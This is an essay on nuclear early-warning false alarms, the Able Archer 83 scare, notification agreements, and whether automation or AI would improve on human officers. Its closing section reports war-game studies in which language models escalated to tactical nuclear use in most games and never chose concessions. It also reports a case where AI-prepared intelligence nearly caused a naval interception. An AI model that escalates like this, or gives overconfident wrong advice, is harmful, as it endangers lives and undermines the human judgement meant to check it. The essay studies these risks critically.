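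Good records help with both problems by showing how often the equipment fails and whether officers are dismissing too many warnings. Before June 1980, nobody at NORAD recorded false messages from its computers, although its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year.

All these checks take time, and the main way to gain time is to build forces that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines at sea. Bombers can also escape if their crews start the engines early enough, which is why Hart and Goldwater called SAC's decision to send out the crews "prudent". The decision might not have reassured an opponent who noticed, however.

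Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike are expensive, and they would not have removed the Soviet fear of a strike on the leadership. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate are also more likely to accept risky forms of automation.

### How much does a second check help?

A simple calculation shows why one good officer is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has twelve serious false alarms in 40 years, and that a single officer has to stop each one. If the officer is right 95% of the time, the chance of stopping all twelve is 0.95¹², or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that at least one gets through. War would be less likely than that, because the alarm would still have to convince the country's leaders.

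If a second check is just as good and fully independent of the first, the chance that both fail on the same alarm is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Over twelve alarms, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 3%.

Real checks usually share some weaknesses, such as the same data, training or software. Suppose that a fifth of each check's failures have a common cause that defeats both. Of the 5% failure rate, 1 percentage point is then shared and 4 points are separate:

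P(both fail) = 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0116

P(at least one of twelve gets through) = 1 − (1 − 0.0116)¹² ≈ 13%

A third check with the same shared weakness would reduce this to only about 11%. Keeping two checks but halving the share of failures with a common cause, perhaps by using a different type of sensor, would reduce it to about 8%. In this example, making the checks more different helps more than adding another similar one.

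Checks can also wrongly reject a warning of a real attack. Suppose each check does so in 5% of real attacks. The result depends on how many checks must confirm a warning before it goes forward. The table assumes the checks are independent.

| Rule for accepting a warning | At least one of twelve false alarms gets through | A real attack is missed |
|---|---|---|
| One check decides | 46% | 5% |
| Either of two is enough | 71% | 0.25% |
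| Both of two must confirm | 3% | 10% |
| Two of three must confirm | 8% | 0.7% |
| All three must confirm | 0.15% | 14% |

Requiring both checks to confirm an attack makes a false alarm much less likely to get through, but it doubles the chance of missing a real attack. Requiring any two of three checks to agree does fairly well on both counts. However, this needs a third independent way to detect missiles, and the American system used only infrared and radar.

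A government whose forces could not survive an attack has the most to lose from a missed warning, so it has a reason to choose a looser rule and accept more false alarms.

### Can extra safeguards make a system less safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that safeguards could cause accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly linked that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. An extra safeguard is one more part that can break or interact with the others. It may also hide a fault, because the system keeps running on its backup, or give people the confidence to take more risks.

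The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this argument on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one incident he described, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Sagan argued that organisations learn poorly from such events because they prefer to blame a cheap part or a careless individual. In later work he added that people may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too.

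Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, used overlapping checks, let junior staff halt an operation and rewarded people who reported mistakes. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's flight deck. The ship's aircraft landed elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day. La Porte and Rochlin replied to critics that they had never promised perfect safety, but had shown that good organisation could make accidents in complex systems much rarer than Perrow's theory suggested.

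The false alarm of November 1979 supports the Berkeley researchers' argument. Officers made sensible use of direct feeds from the sensors, which exposed the error within a minute. NORAD had also learned something by the June 1980 alarms, when it did not launch any fighters. After those alarms, its engineers changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added a display that showed NORAD what it was sending to the other posts.

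The false alarms of June 1980 fit Perrow's argument better. The messages that carried the false numbers were a precaution, sent to show that the lines were working. The filter that engineers installed after the first alarm did not prevent the second, and the search for the fault set off another alert. The military had also not fully learned from the Cuban crisis, because seventeen years later, in 1979, a simulated attack could still reach the screens of officers watching for a real one.

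In 1985 GAO found that the false events had continued after NORAD made its repairs. It also found that computers at NORAD and the other command posts did not process data identically, so officers who saw two different pictures might have had to work out whether one was wrong or the software was different.

The Norwegian case supports Sagan's emphasis on organisations. The safeguard of advance notice was in place, but it failed because one part of the Russian government did not pass a message to another.

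Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had correctly evaluated the false data and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The fact that no war followed is consistent with both views. The senators were probably right about the alarms themselves, since no officer seems to have proposed a launch. But none of the alarms came during an acute confrontation with Moscow, so they are weak evidence of how the same officers would have behaved in one.

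Sagan also asked what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The worry was realistic because Soviet training launches near the Kurils took place only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, the satellites would have detected real launches while SAC's screen showed 200 missiles, and the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the display.

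In these cases, redundancy helped when it gave officers a different kind of evidence but caused trouble when it added equipment to a channel that already had a hidden fault.

### Early warning in 2025 and 2026

Russia's warning system is newer than the one Petrov used, but it has had long gaps in satellite coverage. Its last Soviet-designed warning satellites stopped working in 2014. Russia then had only radars until it launched the first of its new Tundra satellites in November 2015. It launched the sixth in November 2022, but does not publish how many still work.

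Russia has replaced most of its Soviet-era ground radars with a newer type called Voronezh. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged one at Armavir, in southern Russia. That radar does not cover the northern routes that American land-based missiles would take, but losing any radar removes one of the two independent checks in its sector, which makes a satellite error there harder to detect.

The United States relies mainly on the Space-Based Infrared System, whose sixth and last high-orbit satellite was launched in August 2022, and on radars from Alaska to Greenland and Britain. The Space Force planned to launch the first next-generation satellite in 2025, but delays pushed the launch into 2026. The Space Force is also building a network of low-orbit satellites that can track a missile after its engines have stopped. Satellites at different heights and angles are less likely to suffer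 from the same glare or breakdown. But they are still infrared sensors that depend on shared software, so they do not replace radar as a second check.

Each country could in principle use the other's sensors to check its own. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data, but they never opened it.

### Would governments give up launch on warning?

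Neither the United States nor Russia has given up the option to launch on warning. In 2013 President Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans. In its 2022 policy review, the Biden administration kept the ability to launch during an attack but said the United States did not rely on it. But Congress has repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of its land-based missiles.

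Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows the president to use nuclear weapons in several situations, including when Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory. The president does not have to wait for an explosion first, although Podvig believes that Russian leaders, like their Soviet predecessors, normally would. Podvig's view is consistent with the doctrine, which permits a nuclear response to such data but does not require one.

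Proposals range from removing launch on warning from the war plans to storing warheads away from their missiles. Bruce Blair argued for taking Minuteman missiles off high alert, because a false warning is more dangerous when missiles can be launched within minutes. Opponents reply that a country that lowered its readiness would have to raise it again in a crisis, and that both sides might then race to do so. This is a serious objection to separating warheads from missiles, because each country could see the other putting them back. It applies less to a change of plan that keeps the missiles ready but requires commanders to wait for explosions before launching. Such a change is harder for the other side to verify, but it would reduce the danger of a false alarm even if only one country made it.

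Some governments may also see a benefit in the danger. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists launch on warning among the policies leaders can use to limit their own options and make their nuclear threats more believable. A leader who wants that effect has little reason to give up the policy.

Diplomatic conditions have also become less favourable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The US Defense Department has reported for several years that China, which long planned to retaliate only after an attack, is moving part of its nuclear force towards launch on warning.

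## How can exercises and alerts be made harder to misread?

In November 1983 Soviet commanders had to judge why NATO was rehearsing a nuclear release, and no sensor could show them the reason. Caspar Weinberger, then the US defence secretary, had faced the same problem with North Korea. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalled the North moving large amounts of equipment into position for an annual exercise. He said everybody knew it was only a manoeuvre, but he kept asking "What if it isn't?" and worrying about the five days the United States would have lost.

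Western officials thought Moscow could hardly misread NATO because it had so many spies inside the alliance. One former British official told Heuser they assumed Moscow had "almost real-time intelligence of what we were doing". She adds that Western services apparently left some known spies in place so that the papers those spies stole would show NATO's plans were defensive. But the services did not know who all the spies were, or how analysts in East Berlin and Moscow would explain the papers to their superiors. Telling the other side directly would at least have let NATO choose the message.

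### Night Train and the first warnings

Perroots suggested moving Able Archer away from the 7 November holiday. According to a British paper of May 1984, that year's exercise was still expected in November, so the month probably did not change, though NATO may have avoided the holiday itself.

The next large American nuclear exercise was Night Train 84, a worldwide command-post exercise in April 1984. Colin Powell, then Weinberger's military assistant, wrote in a memorandum about it that such an exercise could show "strength of purpose" but could also look like an intention to use nuclear weapons. He worried about its effect on arms talks and summit preparations. *British documents confirm UK alerted US to danger of Able Archer 83* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, dates the memorandum to April 1984 and suggests that British warnings may have prompted it.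 But the Archive's own description of the document dates it to 8 December 1983, more than three months before the main British report.

On 29 March 1984, Herbert Meyer, vice chairman of the council that prepares joint US intelligence assessments, wrote to the head of the CIA about the exercises due to begin a few days later. In *Memorandum From the Vice Chairman of the National Intelligence Council (Meyer)*, Meyer (1984) wrote that if Able Archer had scared the Soviets, the coming exercises, which would include the live firing of a Poseidon submarine-launched missile, "could really frighten them". In the declassified text, Meyer asks only whether to tell the defence secretary and other American officials, although the National Security Archive cites the memorandum as a sign that some officials wanted to warn Moscow.

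The Americans do seem to have warned Moscow about a series of their own nuclear exercises. According to a British letter of 4 May, filed with the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Soviet Concern about a Surprise NATO Attack* (1984), they did so "earlier this month" because of the British intelligence report. The letter does not name the exercises, and Night Train had finished in mid-April, so the notice may have concerned something else.

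### Britain's proposal to announce nuclear exercises

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, took the Soviet reaction seriously. Her cabinet secretary, Robert Armstrong, pointed out that the reaction came during a major Soviet holiday, involved real alerts and stayed within the area of the NATO exercise. In April 1984 she told officials to work out how to approach the US government.

A Foreign and Commonwealth Office paper proposed giving Moscow advance notice of high-level nuclear command-post exercises. It also noted with concern that in the previous year or two the Soviet Union had introduced a new state of alert for "sudden attack with weapons of mass destruction".

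British officials did not need to decide whether the Soviet fear was real. They argued that Moscow would want to negotiate if it was afraid, and that if it was pretending, it might reject a balanced offer but the West would lose nothing. Notice given far enough ahead would show that an exercise was part of a normal pattern and unrelated to the latest quarrel, without having to reveal the scenario or restrict the exercise.

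The paper suggested giving Moscow notice of exercises, starting with Able Archer in November 1984 and Wintex, a larger NATO exercise, in early 1985. It recommended that Washington talk to Moscow privately, since consulting NATO first would lead to leaks and give the Soviet Union a chance to divide the allies. One risk was that NATO would set a precedent it could not easily abandon if Moscow gave no notice in return.

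This proposal dealt with the exercise that had caused the trouble, unlike most of the agreements signed later in the decade. Thatcher approved handing it to the Americans on 8 May. It is unclear whether anyone then gave Moscow formal notice of Able Archer 84.

### Did the scare change Reagan's policy?

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, stressing common interests and the danger of misunderstanding. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that this marked a real change of policy, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. She attributed it to Reagan's growing fear of accidental nuclear war in the autumn of 1983. Able Archer came after he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and received a briefing on American nuclear war plans.

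Reagan's diary supports part of her case. On 16 November, he discussed with Secretary of State George Shultz a way to contact the Soviets outside the bureaucracy. On 18 November, he wrote that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention, without being soft on them. In June 1984, according to the diary extracts in *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013), he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to explore this face to face.

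Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave a different account in a 1988 CIA memorandum that the State Department printed. He said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid "in strange ways we could not let bother us" or faking fear to sway American policy. Reagan had long planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, so the January speech was a natural step. But in 2009 McFarlane recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during the Asian trip.

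The 2009 recollection is hard to accept because Washington paid little attention to the alert that month and McFarlane had earlier failed to remember the exercise at all. The 1988 version is more plausible but still conflicts with the diary. In both, Reagan thought the Soviets might be paranoid, but he wrote in the diary that he wanted to reassure them, while McFarlane remembered him wanting to ignore their fears.

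Reagan's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. But the published entries for November 1983 do not mention Able Archer, and he had other reasons to think the Soviets were frightened. He had already proposed advance notice of missile launches and major strategic exercises in a speech in Berlin in June 1982. The wider scare probably strengthened his existing wish to talk, but there is little evidence that Able Archer itself changed his policy.

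### The Stockholm rules on military exercises

European governments already had some rules on announcing exercises. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political commitment rather than a treaty, they gave 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The threshold of 9,000 that Heuser gives comes from a later agreement.

American officials looked for ways around the Helsinki rules. According to Unredacted (2014), in 1976 they wanted to call Reforger a "military movement" instead of a manoeuvre to avoid having to announce it. A draft press release from the same period described Able Archer as a command-post exercise without mentioning nuclear weapons. According to Unredacted, the United States probably did not announce the 1983 exercises. That is doubtful for Reforger 83, because the US Army's report records 27 observers attending under the Helsinki provisions, though it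 does not identify their countries.

Thirty-five states agreed on stricter rules in Stockholm in September 1986. The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) required 42 days' written notice of ground exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The notice had to give the purpose, dates, area and forces. For most exercises with at least 17,000 troops, the host had to invite every other state to send two observers. The host had to brief the observers and give them a map, but could keep them out of restricted sites.

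The states also exchanged annual calendars of planned exercises and accepted a limited number of inspections that they could not refuse. NATO had wanted lower thresholds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, NATO's military advisers did not think the compromise would make much practical difference.

The Stockholm rules would have covered Reforger 83, including its airlift of about 16,000 soldiers, because they also applied to large troop transfers into Europe. They would not have covered Able Archer, since they dealt with formations of troops "in the field", not with headquarters staff.

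These rules would not have covered the Soviet alert of 2 November either, since they counted aircraft only as part of a large ground exercise or landing. Even a large ground alert would not have needed 42 days' notice if commanders called it without warning their own troops; a government then had to notify the others only when the troops started. This exception let armies test their readiness, but a surprise test is also one of the activities an opponent is most likely to misread.

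### Agreements between Washington and Moscow

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, with a dedicated link for written messages. Their staff send the notices that arms agreements require, in agreed formats. The separate "hotline", dating from 1963, is for leaders in a crisis. Setting up the centres did not oblige either government to announce headquarters exercises, but either could send extra messages as a gesture of goodwill, so the centres could have carried the kind of notice Britain proposed in 1984.

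A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and remains valid for four days if the launch is delayed. Earlier agreements covered only some launches, such as those going beyond a country's own territory toward the other side.

The 1988 agreement would have helped with the Soviet submarine launches near the Kurils in March 1980. It would not have applied to Able Archer, which involved only simulated launches, or to the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. In Petrov's case there was no launch to announce, and he could have learned nothing from the absence of a notice, since an attacker would be very unlikely to send one.

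In September 1989 the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement that did cover nuclear exercises. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, as published by the US Department of Defense, requires each country to give 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year that includes heavy bombers, even if it holds several. Able Archer 83 would almost certainly have fallen outside the agreement because it was a NATO exercise and its B-52 flights were simulated, although a few American bomber officers took part.

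The other 1989 agreement, on dangerous military activities, dealt with accidents between forces operating close together. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* lists four subjects in the agreement, which are unintended border crossings, dangerous use of lasers, disruption in agreed "special caution areas" and interference with command networks. The treaty text published by the United Nations (1990) covers interference with command networks only if it could harm people or equipment.

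This agreement would not have covered Able Archer either. It also would not have covered the deliberate American probing flights of the early 1980s, because officials said it applied only to unintentional acts. Its ban on interfering with command networks could still matter in a crisis, when a headquarters that suddenly loses contact with its forces may think an attack has begun.

| Measure | What governments must do | Would it have covered Able Archer 83? |
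|---|---|---|
| Stockholm rules, 1986 | Give 42 days' notice of large ground exercises and admit observers to the largest | No, but it would have covered Reforger 83 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Maintain a permanent link for notices | Only if NATO governments had chosen to use it |
| Missile-launch agreement, 1988 | Give 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | No |
| Strategic-exercises agreement, 1989 | Give 14 days' notice of one exercise a year with heavy bombers | Almost certainly not |
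| Dangerous military activities agreement, 1989 | Avoid and resolve accidental clashes | No |

### Which of these channels still work?

The link between the risk reduction centres has stayed in use during the war in Ukraine. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it said it would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. That agreement is separate from New START, so the treaty's expiry in February 2026 did not end it. In November 2024 Russia used the link to warn Washington shortly before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia thereby let American officers know that the launch their satellites would detect was not aimed at them.

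The strategic-exercises agreement has no expiry date, and a country must give 12 months' notice to leave it. Neither the United States nor Russia had announced its withdrawal from either of the 1989 agreements by the end of 2025.

The Stockholm rules have fared worse. Their successor, the Vienna Document, lowered the main threshold to 9,000 troops, but Russia stopped supplying the annual military data it requires in 2023. Some observation has continued, and in September 2025 American officers watched part of Zapad-2025, a Russian–Belarusian exercise, at Belarus's invitation.

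NATO now publicises its main nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, held each October. In 2025 it announced the start date, the host bases and the number of aircraft a few days ahead, and said the aircraft would carry no live weapons. Russia usually announces its annual nuclear exercise, Grom, to the public on the day it fires the missiles. But in October 2022, eight months into the war in Ukraine, the Pentagon confirmed that Russia had notified the United States beforehand. NATO's press statements are voluntary and do not replace a message to the officers who watch for an attack. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch failed to reach those officers in Russia.

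The United States and China have fewer arrangements. They set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, and in 2014 agreed on voluntary notices of major military activities and rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and the two presidents agreed to restore them in November 2023. In November 2025 the two defence ministers agreed to set up further military channels.

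China and Russia have had a missile-launch notification agreement since 2009, but as of the end of 2025 China had no equivalent with the United States. It did give Washington some notice before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. That was useful, but a government can stop giving voluntary notice in a crisis, when it would matter most.

### Can an announcement be a trick?

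A government can use an announced exercise as cover for an attack. In February 2022, Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus, where they had gone for an announced exercise. Repeated false alarms can also make an opponent less attentive. The 1984 estimate suggested that the Soviet Union might be trying to "desensitize" the United States to high levels of military activity, so that later moves would attract less notice. Regular announced exercises could have the same effect.

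A made-up example shows how much an announcement should reassure the other side. Suppose that 1 large exercise in 1,000 is cover for an attack, that governments announce 95% of their honest exercises, and that attackers announce half of the exercises they use as cover. An announced exercise would then hide an attack about once in 1,900 cases, and an unannounced one about once in 100. If attackers always announced, the figure for announced exercises would be about 1 in 950, roughly what it would be without any system of notices. An announcement from a determined deceiver therefore gives no reassurance, but it is dangerous only if the other side stops watching. The system also has a drawback, because an honest exercise whose notice goes astray would look about ten times as suspicious as it would with no system.

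States therefore need to back their notices with evidence that an attacker would find hard to fake. In early 2022 American officials did not believe Russia's talk of exercises, partly because its army had moved blood supplies towards the border. Reagan's public trip to Asia, which began on 8 November during Able Archer 83, was some evidence against a planned attack, although a suspicious analyst could have argued that he was safer there.

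Another objection is that cancelling exercises could weaken deterrence. NATO holds nuclear exercises partly to show that it could use the weapons, and cancelling one under pressure might look weak. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, gave that reason for going ahead with Steadfast Noon in October 2022. That spring, the United States had postponed and then cancelled a routine Minuteman missile test so that Russia would not misread it. There is no sign that the cancellation weakened deterrence, but a single missile test is easier to give up than an annual exercise involving many allies.

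This objection applies much less to advance notice, which does not require a government to cancel anything. If an exercise is meant to impress an opponent, telling the opponent about it should help. The main loss is surprise, which commanders need in some readiness tests.

Making the exercise itself less alarming has greater drawbacks. Adamsky, whose work Heuser cites, argues that an exercise meant to deter can reach a "tipping point" where it starts to look like a threat, though planners may not know where that point lies. McFarlane said he had wanted some "very obvious missing players" in Able Archer 83 so that Moscow could tell it was an exercise. But NATO's historian denies that anyone had planned for national leaders to take part.

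Leaving leaders out of an exercise makes it easier to recognise as an exercise, but also less useful as practice. Jones reports that after a nuclear-release drill in March 1983, General Richard Stilwell, a senior Pentagon official, pushed for more senior players in Washington because taking an alliance from crisis to war was "demanding". One compromise would be for leaders to rehearse separately, at another time of year and without simultaneous drills at air bases. They would still practise the decisions, and an opponent would not see leaders, headquarters and aircraft all preparing for nuclear war in the same week.

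## Would automation or AI do better than a human officer?

People who want humans to keep control of nuclear weapons often cite Petrov as proof, because he correctly disbelieved a computer's report of an attack. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that most people have someone like Petrov in mind when they call for a "human in the loop", meaning someone who must approve a machine's action before it takes effect.

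Petrov showed only that an experienced officer could outdo the software of 1983. People caused other false alarms, including the Soviet training-mode alarm of 1978. Petrov also thought his colleagues would have confirmed the attack. If he was right, safety depended on having him on duty, and another officer might have made things worse. He was also checking a detection at the lowest of four command posts, a long way from any decision to launch.

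A simple rule might have done as well as Petrov did, if somebody had thought of it beforehand. A program that confirmed an attack only after radar had also detected it would have rejected the alarm, and so would one that treated any report of fewer than ten missiles as doubtful.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. The balance between them depends heavily on what the AI is used for.

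| Use | What the machine does | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Turns sensor data into a warning | Compares many sensors quickly | Confident errors in conditions nobody tested |
| Advising commanders | Summarises evidence and suggests responses | Wide knowledge, no fatigue | People adopt its mistakes as their own |
| Ordering or carrying out a launch | Sends or executes the order when set conditions hold | Retaliation even if the leaders are dead | Nobody may be able to stop an error |

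### Detecting launches

Computers have done much of this work for decades. Oko's software picked out launches in 1983, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing American warning systems as semi-automated.

The case for more automation is strongest here. Agahi expects AI to improve how these systems process and verify data and present it to commanders. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation could also give leaders more time to decide. A program could compare every bright spot in a satellite image with the Sun's position, the cloud cover and the radar tracks almost instantly. If sunlit clouds did cause the alarm of September 1983, such a program could have flagged that the satellite, the Sun and the Montana missile field had lined up, which Petrov could hardly have worked out in five minutes.

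It is hard to show that the program can be trusted. Satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so engineers have real data on what a launch looks like. But they have no data on a large nuclear attack, and very little on the unusual conditions that can look like one.

If a system runs for *n* nights without a false alarm, a standard statistical rule lets engineers be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* per night. Ten years without a false alarm would put the rate below roughly 1 in 1,200 nights. Showing that it was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 820 years without one. Engineers can simulate more nights, but only under conditions they think to include, and Oko's designers had apparently overlooked misleading glare.

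The type of program matters too. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish programs that follow rules written by experts from newer ones that learn from examples. Rule-based programs work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones. Programs that learn can handle more variety, but an enemy might fool them with specially designed signals or tamper with their training data. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues considered these tools too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved greatly since then, but there are still no real attacks to test it on.

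Copies of one program also tend to make the same mistakes when given the same data, whereas officers at four command posts may disagree about a strange signal. Extra copies therefore provide little of the independent confirmation that helped officers end the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### Advising commanders

An AI system can influence a nuclear decision without any authority over the weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces. The strategy relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same plan.

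Two studies from 2026 give reason to doubt that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, stay steady under pressure. Supporters of AI advisers can still point out that software does not get tired or frightened, whereas Petrov froze in front of his screen for several seconds.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose a move at the same time from a list that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Every game included nuclear threats or alerts. Depending on the model, 64% to 86% of games reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

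GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a warning of incoming missiles always comes with a deadline, and a model whose advice changes this much under time pressure lacks the steadiness that was supposed to be its main advantage over a person.

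Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a player's move with a more violent one and told only that player it was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way, although the model had already chosen very aggressive moves. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with single questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers asked eight models each question five times, shuffling the order of the answers, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses. Nearly all of these were threats,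 and every model chose to use the weapons less than 2% of the time.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike made three of the models significantly more likely to choose a nuclear option, by up to 8 percentage points. The most consistent model, a version of Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

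The two studies differ sharply on how readily models use nuclear weapons. The models in Payne's study faced an opponent who kept escalating, and they could win, which probably encouraged them to escalate too. Jensen and colleagues asked models for one decision at a time. Neither set-up is much like a warning centre. In the benchmark a model could not ask for more information, yet in 1983 Perroots advised continuing to watch, and Petrov reported a fault. A test without those options cannot show whether a model would have done what either man did.

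Neither study included human players for comparison. Developers have since released newer models, so the results describe the versions tested, not AI in general. Older experiments are now mainly of historical interest, including a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested tended to escalate.

### Why can a human check fail?

A human officer adds no safeguard by approving everything a machine recommends. In September 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, in The Straits Times, relayed a CNN report of what can happen then. Four anonymous sources told CNN that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used AI to prepare the intelligence report, which was wrong. According to Keating, military aircraft were already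 in the air when somebody discovered the error, and one source thought the incident "almost started a war".

Humans were in the loop throughout. Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. That is plausible, but CNN did not explain how the analyst had used AI or how the mistake was discovered, so the analyst may simply have been careless. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden their uncertainty, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

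Experiments have measured the bias in simpler tasks. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid caught 59% of the problems it failed to report, while students without an aid caught 97% of the same problems. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

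In a larger experiment, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew the most, and people with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust AI. This fits Petrov, who knew Oko's software well enough to find its high reliability rating suspicious. But neither experiment tested trained warning officers.

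A real air-defence crew offers a closer comparison. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery. The crew's situation, as the British inquiry described it, differed from Petrov's on almost every point.

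| Condition | Petrov, 1983 | Patriot crew, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's faults | Had worked on its software | Training concentrated on standard threats, not on false alarms |
| A second source | Operators watching the telescope picture, though from the same satellite | Little access to the wider picture of aircraft in the area |
| Time | Almost five minutes, with impact half an hour away | About one minute |
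| Discretion | Could telephone headquarters and report a fault | Could hold fire, but the screen showed a missile coming at them |

The comparison is not quite fair to the Patriot crew, who thought they might die if they waited. Petrov could reject the alarm without leaving his country defenceless, because others would still be watching when any missiles came within radar range. Even so, the same four conditions help explain why Petrov's check worked and the Patriot crew's failed.

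AI could weaken all four. Nobody can read a modern neural network the way Petrov could read Oko's program, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for working out what happens inside one are still immature. A system that combines data from every sensor into a single assessment may leave the officer with no separate source to consult. If it also speeds up the process, commanders may use the extra minutes to wait for more evidence, or they may expect a faster answer. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed.

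A human officer is a valuable safeguard when thinking independently, but much less so when deferring to the machine. If an officer who would catch 90% of the machine's errors accepts its answer without thinking four times out of five, the share caught falls to 18%, even though a human still formally approves every decision.

### What did Perimeter automate?

Soviet engineers built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, in case an American strike killed the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. It was not yet in service in 1983.

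Somebody first had to switch the system on, presumably in a crisis. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, sensors then watched for the radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who could then fire the rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

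Perimeter automated the judgements that an attack had happened and that nobody was left in charge, as well as the transfer of authority that followed. People still decided whether to switch it on and whether to launch. The journalist David Hoffman wrote in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet officials had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

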